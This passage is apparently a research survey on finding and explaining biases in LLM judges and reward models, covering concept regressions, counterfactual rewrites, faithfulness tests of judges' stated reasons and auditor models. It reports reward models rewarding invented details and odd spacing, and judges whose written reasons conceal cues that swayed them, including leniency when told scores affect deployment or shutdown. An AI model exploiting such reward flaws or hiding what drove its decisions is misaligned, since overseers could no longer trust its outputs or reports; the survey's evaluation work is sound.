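Calderon and colleagues found that "Accuracy" and "Factuality" are among GPT-4o's top concepts but have no weight for people. They suggest that non-expert voters can't check the facts, so they reward answers that seem knowledgeable. That is plausible, but people do give weight to "Expertise" and "Depth of Knowledge", which probably overlap with accuracy. The regression may have divided the weight among these overlapping concepts differently for GPT-4o and for people.

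If two concepts had the same value in every pair, weights of 0.2 and 0, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2 would give identical predictions and identical penalties, so the data would give no basis for choosing between them. If the concepts are only similar, a few pairs can determine how the weight is divided. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations change with the strength of the penalties. For human preferences, a stronger penalty cut the number of non-zero shared weights from 52 to 6. They respond that the leading concepts stay roughly the same, which supports conclusions about those concepts but not a claim that some concept has no weight.

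The scoring procedure may add to the overlap. Gemini compared each pair on up to 20 concepts in a single call, so its overall impression could influence all of them (a halo effect). To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time. The size of the problem is uncertain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 LLM essay graders, at first suggested that their halo effects were at least as large as those of trained people, but a closer comparison found no clear excess.

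The best evidence that Arnaudo and colleagues' method can separate features comes from a test on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted properties, such as years of experience. A model compared the letters feature by feature, without choosing an overall winner. The method recovered all 16 properties, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read the whole set at once. However, the researchers deliberately made the properties almost uncorrelated, so the test provides little evidence that the method can separate overlapping concepts.

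One partial remedy is to measure and report the overlap. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also uses a language model to name the dimensions behind people's choices, and it reports a score for how independent the dimensions are. People could also correct the model's inferences, which improved its predictions of their later choices. A person can say that price mattered and colour didn't, but a correction from an LLM judge would be one more model output of unknown reliability.

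### Blind spots of the naming model

A property that the naming model overlooks never enters the regression. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini proposed nearly the same concepts when they replaced the human preferences with those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suspect that the naming model largely ignores which answer won and describes whatever stands out in the text. The regression can still give these concepts different weights for different judges, but the list mostly reflects what Gemini treats as important in an answer.

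The prompt also steers Gemini towards conventional measures of quality, because every description has to begin "A good response" or "A bad response". That wording suits a concept like "Clarity" much better than one like "ends with a friendly wish". Finding that a judge values "Helpfulness" adds little to knowing that it prefers better answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some more concrete descriptions, including a reward model's preference for answers that end with a summary or state a confidence percentage.

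A more serious gap for anyone studying bias is that Arnaudo and colleagues' prompt tells the judge not to cite length in itself. If a judge favours long essays anyway, the model has to attribute that preference to other features, such as the development of the argument. Their results on a Reddit debating forum suggest that length can matter. The 16 named features correctly predicted, for 62.1% of pairs, which of two replies had changed someone's mind, and word count alone did so for 59.3%.

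A regression could also look better than it is if the judge shares standards with the model that scored the concepts. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to score the concepts, and their regression was most accurate, at 84% to 85%, when predicting Gemini's verdicts. Yet the scores contain more than Gemini's overall opinion. The regression matched 80% of GPT-4o's verdicts, while Gemini's own verdicts matched 74%.

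Using several naming models would help only if most of them lacked the blind spot. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for explanations that combine several indirect measures of what a user wants. Their median recovers a feature's true contribution if more than half of the measures are unbiased on that feature. Without such a majority, no method can guarantee the right answer, and agreement among the measures doesn't show that most of them are unbiased.

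When a regression predicts a judge's verdicts poorly, it may be leaving out something that affects them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes regressions that predict judges' overall verdicts from the scores the same judges gave for each criterion. These scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

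### Weights and causes

A large weight on "Expertise" means a judge tends to choose answers that Gemini considers more expert, when the other concepts' scores are held equal. As with the sparse autoencoder's features, the judge may be responding to something else those answers share, such as a confident tone.

Calderon and colleagues say that their method isn't causal. They argue that a logistic regression can still approximate causal effects if it includes the relevant confounders, and they propose mapping the causal relations between concepts as future work. Including the relevant confounders is hard, because Gemini must have named them as concepts and scored them accurately.

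The experiment with the top four concepts goes further than the regression because it changes the answers and observes the resulting verdicts. But it changes all four concepts at once, along with anything else the writing model alters when told to consider them, so it can't isolate the effect of expertise.

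## Testing an explanation by rewriting the answers

A counterfactual rewrite changes only one property of an answer at a time, unlike Calderon and colleagues' experiment with four concepts. If a judge favours property P, adding P to an answer and changing nothing else should raise the answer's score or its chance of winning, and removing P should lower it. Ye and colleagues tested judges this way for biases they had named in advance. Four studies from 2026 also automate the search for properties, using language models to propose them and to rewrite the answers.

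### What a rewrite has to hold fixed

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's preference for an attribute A as

R(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here r is the reward model's score, x is a prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. The average is over many prompts and pairs. If a friendly closing wish raises one answer's score from 2.0 to 2.6 and another's from 1.5 to 1.7, R(A) for those two pairs is 0.4. Anything the two versions share cancels out, so the analyst doesn't have to list and measure it, as a regression would require.

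The weak point is the rewriter, which may change more than it was told to. In an example from *RewardExplainer*, a user asks why cattle can fly. The explanation under test is that the reward model favours answers that respond directly before adding context. The original answer said both that cattle have wings and that they can't naturally fly. The rewriter put a flat denial at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But this edit also gave a confused answer a clear and correct conclusion, so a reward model that scored only for accuracy might also have given the rewrite a higher score.

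The opposite edit is more informative. Moving the denial from the beginning of a good answer to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The answer was still correct, so the order itself may affect the score.

Several checks can catch bad rewrites:

- **Did the property change?** Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini look for each attribute before and after the edit. Triple spaces between words appeared in none of the originals and 99.2% of the rewrites. Long, multi-sentence bullet points appeared in 29.7% and 77.3%, so many of those pairs didn't differ as intended.
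- **Did anything else change?** A model can rate how minimal each edit is, or look at pairs and guess which attribute the rewriter was told to add. A wrong guess suggests that some other change was more conspicuous.
- **Does the result depend on the rewriter?** Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different companies, since one model's habits are less likely to appear in all three.

However, they usually compared a rewritten answer with the untouched original, so any other change that all three rewriters tend to make, such as tidying sentences, would still count as an effect of the attribute. *RewardExplainer* mentions an earlier remedy, the double rewrite. The rewriter changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the analyst compares the two rewritten versions, which both contain the rewriter's other changes.

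To keep edits local, *RewardExplainer* first has a model quote the passages that show the property, and the rewriter works from those. The average quality of edits that removed a property, as rated by GPT-5 mini, rose from 7.97 to 9.32 out of 10. The cattle rewrites come from this same evaluation, so a high average doesn't guarantee that every edit is clean.

### BiasScope: errors against a correct answer

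Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, count a property as a bias if it leads a judge to make more mistakes. They begin with a library of seven known biases and a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5 72B, and repeat four steps up to four times:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a bias from the library, while trying to keep it worse.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdict. When it picks the worse answer, it has to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning, which tends to expose further biases.
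3. The teacher reads these explanations, names candidate biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher applies each new candidate to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library.

Biases found this way include overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that exactly match the wording of a source or reference, even when other answers are equally correct.

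Lai and colleagues tested seven small judges and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. Error rates on JudgeBench rose by 6.9 percentage points on average. Four of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | Biases kept | Error rate before | Average error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |

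Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models are less affected by biases, because they found fewer in the larger Qwen judges. But the error rate rose more for the 14B judge (10.1 points) than for the 1.5B judge (4.5 points), probably because the smallest judge was already close to guessing.

The number of biases is also unreliable because a candidate passes validation if the judge makes just one extra error. About half the candidates would pass even if the rewrites only shuffled the judge's verdicts at random. The error rates in the last column exaggerate the effect because they are averaged over only the candidates that passed, on the same questions used to select them.

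Lai and colleagues checked whether the teacher had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. Using another model to compare the answers, they found that the two agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so accidental corrections can explain only about two percentage points of the increase.

Length is a bigger problem. Lai and colleagues examined it on RewardBench, a more general set of answer pairs, by cutting the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length:

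| Version of the worse answer | Llama 3.1 8B errors | Mistral 7B errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to exploit various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same rewrite, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Padded to exploit length alone | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Padded, then cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

They argue that the errors remaining after the cut show that length isn't the whole explanation. That is true, but only 3.0 of Llama's 21.5 extra points remain, and 1.4 of Mistral's 20.0. Cutting an answer short can also damage it or remove the biased passage, which would make the other biases look weaker than they are. Mistral made fewer mistakes on the padded-and-cut answers than on the originals, which suggests that cutting does some damage. The experiment can't show how much of the original increase was due to length, but most of it could easily have been.

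### What the error rates on JudgeBench-Pro mean

Lai and colleagues also used their method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3 32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human annotators then removed pairs whose answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178. The rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length should matter less here.

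Four of the five strong judges tested did no better than guessing. GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong 20.4%. The average error rate was 25.9 points higher than on the original benchmark.

An error rate above 50% doesn't mean that biased wording usually fools these judges, because the filter kept only about a fifth of the rewritten pairs, all of which one capable model, Qwen3 32B, had consistently got wrong. Language models often make the same mistakes, so other judges would probably do badly on these pairs too. Some of the questions may also be so hard that Qwen3 32B would have got them wrong without any rewriting. The annotators tried to confirm that bias caused the mistakes, but a more direct test would be to run the same five judges on the unedited pairs. JudgeBench-Pro is more useful for comparing judges than for measuring how often biased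 wording fools them, and a judge can do well on it, as Doubao did.

Lai and colleagues also used the biases to train two judges, on preference data in which the teacher had altered the rejected answers to make judges more likely to favor them. Mistral's error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, and Llama's fell from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the unaltered data instead raised the error rates to 20.6% for Mistral and 23.2% for Llama.

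### HUB-J: departures from human choice

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses human choices as its standard, so it doesn't need questions with correct answers. Its method, HUB-J, looks for possible biases in pairs of answers where people and the judge disagree, since a preference that only the judge has should show up there.

HUB-J then measures the strength of each candidate on pairs where people and the judge agree. It edits the input and records whether the judge changes its verdict. A change puts the judge at odds with people, unless the edit would have changed their minds too. These pairs are different from the ones used to find the candidates, so a candidate has to change verdicts outside the cases that suggested it.

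Figures for the method come from a news report, EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The researchers, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement between people and models. They then measured how often five kinds of edit reversed a verdict:

| Feature | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive-list format | 28.6% |
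| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than average, with a reversal rate of 39.4%. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Not all of these rates measure the effect of presentation alone. An answer rewritten as a comprehensive list may contain more information, and focusing an answer on implementation changes some of its content. Some verdicts might also have changed if the judge had repeated the comparison with the original answers.

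HUB-J corrects the judge's verdicts with a regression instead of retraining the judge. In an invented example of such a correction, the judge gives a list version of the egg answer a 65% chance of beating a plain version. On the log-odds scale used in logistic regression, that is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If the regression estimates that list formatting contributed 0.80, subtracting it leaves −0.18, or a 45% chance, so the plain answer wins. EconoTimes reports that HUB-J's correction fixed about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

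Removing the whole effect can be a mistake if people share part of the preference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that corrections should be relative to human preferences when the aim is to match people, because removing a feature that both value can widen the gap between the judge and people. Suppose lists add 0.80 to the judge's log-odds and 0.50 to people's. The judge overvalues lists by 0.30, but subtracting all 0.80 would make it undervalue them by 0.50. HUB-J reduces this risk by taking its candidates from disagreements, but some risk remains because people can like lists and still like them less than the judge does.

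### RewardExplainer: learning from the rewrites

Testing every explanation with new rewrites is slow. *RewardExplainer* describes how to use the test results to train a small language model to explain a reward model's scores. Given two answers, this explainer lists specific behaviours that might have caused one to score higher.

The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each new pair, and a rewriter tests each one by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Direct preference optimisation then makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass. Once trained, the explainer can explain a new pair without any rewrites.

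This training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4% with Qwen3 4B as the explainer and FsfairX-LLaMA3 as the reward model. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35.6% of the time, and those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes passed 21.1% of the time. Across three reward models and three explainers, the trained versions passed between 38% and 48% of the time, so most explanations still failed at least one test. If each edit independently had an even chance of raising or lowering the score, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests.

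Misleading rewrites can also teach the explainer to give wrong explanations. The cattle explanation passed both tests, but the edit that made the answer more direct also fixed its confused conclusion. Training on cases like this rewards the explainer for naming directness when the reward model may have responded mainly to accuracy.

In a more convincing example, a user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer works through the steps and arrives at 24, while the other just states 4. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B gives the first 4.81 and the second 2.39. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.59, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.31. The rewriter had instructions to preserve errors, so the reward model seems to give credit for showing work even when the work is wrong.

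The researchers then looked for biases in 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They filtered the explanations with rewrites, combined similar ones, and arrived at six mechanisms. They illustrated each with a question about a model whose accuracy was 68% and should now be 70%, give or take two points. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | How the rewrite changes the plain answer |
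|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the estimate in different words |
| Polished prestige style | Says "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the user's earlier figure of 68% first |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

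The last rewrite is the clearest fault, because nothing in the question supports that confidence figure. Others are debatable, since repeating the user's numbers can show how the answer follows from them, and some users would want to hear about precision and recall. The rewrites can show that the reward model responds to these behaviours, but GPT-5.5 helped decide which behaviours had too little to do with quality.

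### Debiasing with the discovered mechanisms

To reduce these biases, the researchers took pairs of answers with known human preferences and had GPT-4o add one of the mechanisms to the rejected answer. They discarded rewrites that made the rejected answer as good as the preferred one, then trained the reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual loss. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

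RewardHackBench tests resistance to answers that exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and JudgeBiasBench is the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. Higher scores are better on both.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
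| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data worked best in every row, but ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The advantage of targeted data was larger on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models. That benchmark closely resembles the targeted training data because it also adds attractive cues to worse answers. Scores on JudgeBench, which measures general judging ability, changed by less than two points in each case.

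Most of the six mechanisms concern style and presentation, yet RM-Mistral-7B did slightly worse on style with targeted data than with ordinary data (75.1 against 75.7), and worse on surface manipulation (83.3 against 86.4). It did better on sycophancy (78.6 against 72.4), broken reasoning and off-topic answers. The training may have made the model less sensitive to attractive wording in general, without fixing the specific biases the explainer identified. Adding arbitrary cues to the rejected answers, instead of the discovered mechanisms, would show how much the explanations contributed.

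### Searching for biases in a reward model

Wang and colleagues use a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide which of a reward model's preferences are faults. They count an attribute as a bias if R(A) is above zero and Claude prefers the version with the attribute in less than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a win. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhou and colleagues also found this model highly susceptible to several biases.

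For each of 20 topics, a language model reads a set of scored answers and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores that this model sees, so that it looks for flaws in answers that actually scored well. They test each attribute with rewrites, keep those that the reward model favors most and Claude favors least, and ask for variations on them. They repeat this for several rounds.

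The best example of what the search can find began with a typo in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Claude prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first guess, that the reward model preferred typos, was wrong, since the model penalised them. But variations on that guess led to the discovery of a preference for extra spaces, which few analysts would think to list as a candidate. This preference appeared in most of the conversational topics that called for plain text.

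On questions about invented events, the search also suggested that the reward model favours a short quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested made-up details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while Claude preferred the versions with made-up details only 15.6% of the time. This finding matters more in practice because a model trained with this reward could learn to invent convincing evidence. It is less likely to learn to put three spaces between words, because it would rarely write that way and so would rarely be rewarded for it.

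The search produced 17 candidates from seven topics, and ten passed a strict statistical test on new prompts for both the reward model and Claude. It probably missed others. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases, the language model was best at proposing the right attribute when many of the sampled answers had it and many didn't. Testing variations over several rounds found more biases than testing the same number of candidates in one round, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

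### One edit under four standards

Suppose a rewriter adds a friendly wish to the end of the short egg answer and the judge then likes it more. The four methods would require different further evidence before counting this as a bias:

| Method | Evidence that the friendly wish is a bias |
|---|---|
| *BiasScope* | Adding it to answers with the wrong cooking time makes the judge choose them more often |
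| *Auditing the Judge* | Adding it makes the judge abandon a verdict it shared with people |
| *RewardExplainer* | Adding it raises the score, removing it lowers the score, and the wish seems unrelated to quality |
| Wang and colleagues | The reward model prefers it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't |

BiasScope has the firmest standard, but it needs questions with correct answers and can't detect a preference that only affects the choice between two correct answers. HUB-J can detect such a preference if the people whose verdicts it uses judge quality well. If the friendly wish sways them too, their verdicts won't reveal the judge's preference for it.

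Rewrites alone can't show whether a judge's preference is good or bad. *RewardExplainer* found that RM-Mistral-7B favours friendly, validating language, but also direct answers and solutions in ordered steps. Wang and colleagues mostly let Claude decide which preferences are biases, which saves human work but makes the results depend on Claude's own preferences. One of their 17 candidate biases involved a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which many people would consider good advice. The method would also miss any bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

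## Asking judges for their reasons

The simplest way to explain a verdict is to ask the judge for its reasons. Many judging prompts already do this, and it adds only a few dozen tokens to the output. Asking doesn't require rewriting answers or having access to the model's internals, and it explains a single verdict in plain language.

A written reason is faithful if it names what produced the verdict, which is a stricter requirement than being true. Suppose a judge picks the long egg answer and writes, correctly, that it covers softer yolks as well as firm ones. If the judge would still pick the answer without the extra times, but would reject it without the friendly wish, then the wish decided the verdict and the reason is unfaithful.

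Reading a reason doesn't show whether it is faithful, even when the reader is another model. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated the correctness of explanations that models gave for denying requests. They scored 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, but the scores barely tracked faithfulness (AUC 0.54 to 0.56). The scores were also poor at predicting whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked about that outcome instead, one reached an AUC of 0.97.

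### Adding a cue that should not count

The standard test of faithfulness is to add a cue and check whether the written reason mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues' 2023 finding that models swayed by a biasing cue give plausible reasons that omit it. To test a judge, the tester labels one answer as new and the other as old, then swaps the labels and changes nothing else. If the verdict changes, the labels caused the change, and a faithful reason should mention them.

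Any added text might change a few verdicts, so it helps to include a placebo in the test. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a note with a source's name but no claim had about the same effect as a neutral note of equal length. Telling the judge in a note that a fault was present affected its verdicts far more than asking it to check for the fault.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran the label test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The labels dated a text to 2025 or 1950, or attributed it to an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source.

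GPT-4o chose the first of two ELI5 answers in 72 of 100 pairs when the first was labelled new and the second old, but in only 42 when the labels were swapped. The answers stayed in the same order, so position can't explain the difference. At least 30 verdicts changed with the labels, yet none of GPT-4o's 200 written reasons mentioned the dates. They referred instead to qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness.

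The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge chose the first text when that text had the row's first label rather than the second.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert or unknown | +18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown | +7 | +14 | +3 | +6 |
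| Human or LLM | +4 | +16 | +6 | +22 |
| LLM or unknown | +4 | +4 | +5 | +5 |

These are net differences, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out, and some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance. The acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges under every label.

The prompt may partly explain why no justification mentioned the date. Judges had to give a verdict first and then briefly explain why the chosen response was better. A reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and the wording directs judges to compare the texts. A judge could leave out the date because a date doesn't make an answer better. The experiment shows that ordinary justifications conceal the effect of a label, but not that a judge would also omit it if asked directly what had affected its choice.

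### Mentioning a cue without using it

Some judges do mention the labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench, but the rate varied widely:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Net shift | Reasons that mention the label |
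|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | ELI5 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | 0 | 25% |

The ethnicity results show that a mention isn't evidence of influence. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in nearly half its reasons, but the label had almost no net effect on its verdicts. A judge can mention a label in order to dismiss it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore separates three things: whether the model mentions a cue in its reasoning, whether it says it decided to act on the cue, and whether changing the reasoning would change the answer.

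The rate of mention is also more informative when it covers only the verdicts that changed. If a label affects 30 of 100 verdicts, the reasons for the other 70 may correctly omit it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies this restriction in its test for unverbalised biases. A property counts as one if adding it changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

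In tests of decisions about people rather than the grading of answers, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. Claude mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Both reasons referred to real figures, so checking them against the application would not have exposed the bias.

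A label might also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using five small open models that compared near-identical summaries. They report that when the verdict stayed the same, the labels changed the explanation by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The figure of 0.78 is hard to believe. The measure is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the similarity between the two explanations' embeddings, so texts with a similarity of 0 would score 0.5. A score of 0.78 implies a similarity of −0.56, as if two explanations of the same comparison were nearly opposite in meaning. In the same study, padding one summary or making it sound more confident changed the explanations by only 0.08 to 0.28.

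### Judges that reason before the verdict

When a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning can affect the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that such a judge's verdict merely transcribes a decision already made in the reasoning. The reasoning can still leave out what led to that decision.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. The judge labelled answers safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt had an extra sentence about what the scores would mean for the graded model. Without that sentence, the judge flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful answers. When it was told that high scores would lead to the model's deployment to millions of users, it flagged 23.3%, a fall of 9.8 points. The fall was 7.1 points when it was told that low scores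 would lead to retraining, and 2.3 points when it was told that they would lead to shutdown.

A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in any of 4,560 reasoning texts. The search could have missed an unusual paraphrase, but it covered five categories of wording, so the judges are unlikely to have discussed the consequences often. The 9.8-point fall is the largest in the study and probably overstates the typical effect.

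Reasoning models seem to report influences more often than other models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites evidence of this, but it also cites a finding that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mention their use of a hint less than 20% of the time. More reasoning can make a judge less biased without making its reasons more faithful. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on reasoning mode raised judges' consistency under padding from 73.9% to 83.5%. This result doesn't show whether the remaining biased verdicts came with accurate reasons.

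Reasoning doesn't always reduce bias either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and gave a randomly chosen low score as its previous grade. Seven of eight judges lowered their scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning with one model on one task, and it didn't reduce the effect. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models also have a bias of their own, towards answers with phrases that imitate reflection.

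Tapwal and colleagues try to tie the verdict more closely to the reasons. Their judge first writes notes on each summary with quoted evidence, then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and then gives a verdict. In one test, they showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges using an ordinary prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% under the new procedure. The notes make a verdict easier to trace, but the judge sees the labels while writing the notes, so a label can still influence which evidence it quotes.

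### Checking the stated reasons

Another approach is to generate reasons freely and keep only those that pass a check. Gajcin and colleagues do this with the "because" and "despite" concepts from the fish-head example, checking them against the words that influenced the judge.

To turn many local reasons into global rules, the method groups similar concepts and has a language model propose a common name for each group. A second tool estimates whether each concept implies the proposed name, and the method merges only the concepts that do. Several rounds of this produce a short list of rules such as "harmful if the request involves violence, despite a fictional setting".

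These checks are useful but limited. The first ties a concept to influential words, and the second tests whether a summary follows from the concepts it replaces. Gajcin and colleagues say the concepts are verified as sufficient to flip the decision, but the published procedure never reruns the judge after editing a concept. If the words "cut off" influenced a verdict, they would support both "violence" and "distressing imagery", and the first check can't determine which concept mattered.

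A separate test is how well the rules predict the judge's decisions. For LlamaGuard, the second judge in the study, they matched between 57% and 97% of decisions, depending on the dataset. A simpler method that builds rules from individual words matched more decisions on five of the seven datasets, but on some of those five it scored badly on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

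The rules didn't clearly help people either. Eighteen participants saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted a judge's decisions on ten requests. Those who saw the concept rules rated them as more useful than the other group rated the word rules, but their predictions were right 60% of the time, against 58% for the other group.

### A second model as auditor

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) has a second model inspect the first one's reasoning and then give its own answer. The first model was Qwen2.5 72B, and most of the tests used multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading cue in the prompt. The second model saw the same prompt, including the cue, but got no warning about bias.

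The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. The figures in brackets show how the auditor did when it answered alone.

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 (81.0) | 82.8 (78.0) | 94.0 (93.5) | 64.0 (59.5) |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 (72.5) | 71.5 (59.0) | 93.0 (89.5) | 89.0 (88.5) |
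| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 (86.5) | 62.0 (75.5) | 90.5 (95.0) | 82.5 (81.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 (77.5) | 58.5 (50.5) | 79.0 (93.5) | 69.0 (62.5) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 (87.5) | 50.0 (82.0) | 80.5 (97.0) | 71.5 (88.0) |

The best auditor depends on the bias. GPT-4o was the best of the five on the first three cues, but GLM-5 was much better when the user had stated an opinion. Choosing the auditor by type of cue gave 88.4% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no audit. All of the gain over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 when the user had stated an opinion. Choosing the auditor this way requires knowing in advance which bias is present.

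These gains may not have come from inspecting the reasoning. On the user's-opinion cue, Qwen with GLM-5 as its auditor scored 89.0%, and GLM-5 alone scored 88.5%, so replacing Qwen with GLM-5 would have worked about as well. In a separate test on pairs of answers with known preferences, a GPT-4o audit raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, but GPT-4o alone reached 58.5%. The strongest evidence for auditing is GPT-4o's result on the majority-opinion cue, where the pair did better than either model alone. An auditor that saw Qwen's answer but not its reasoning would be a useful comparison.

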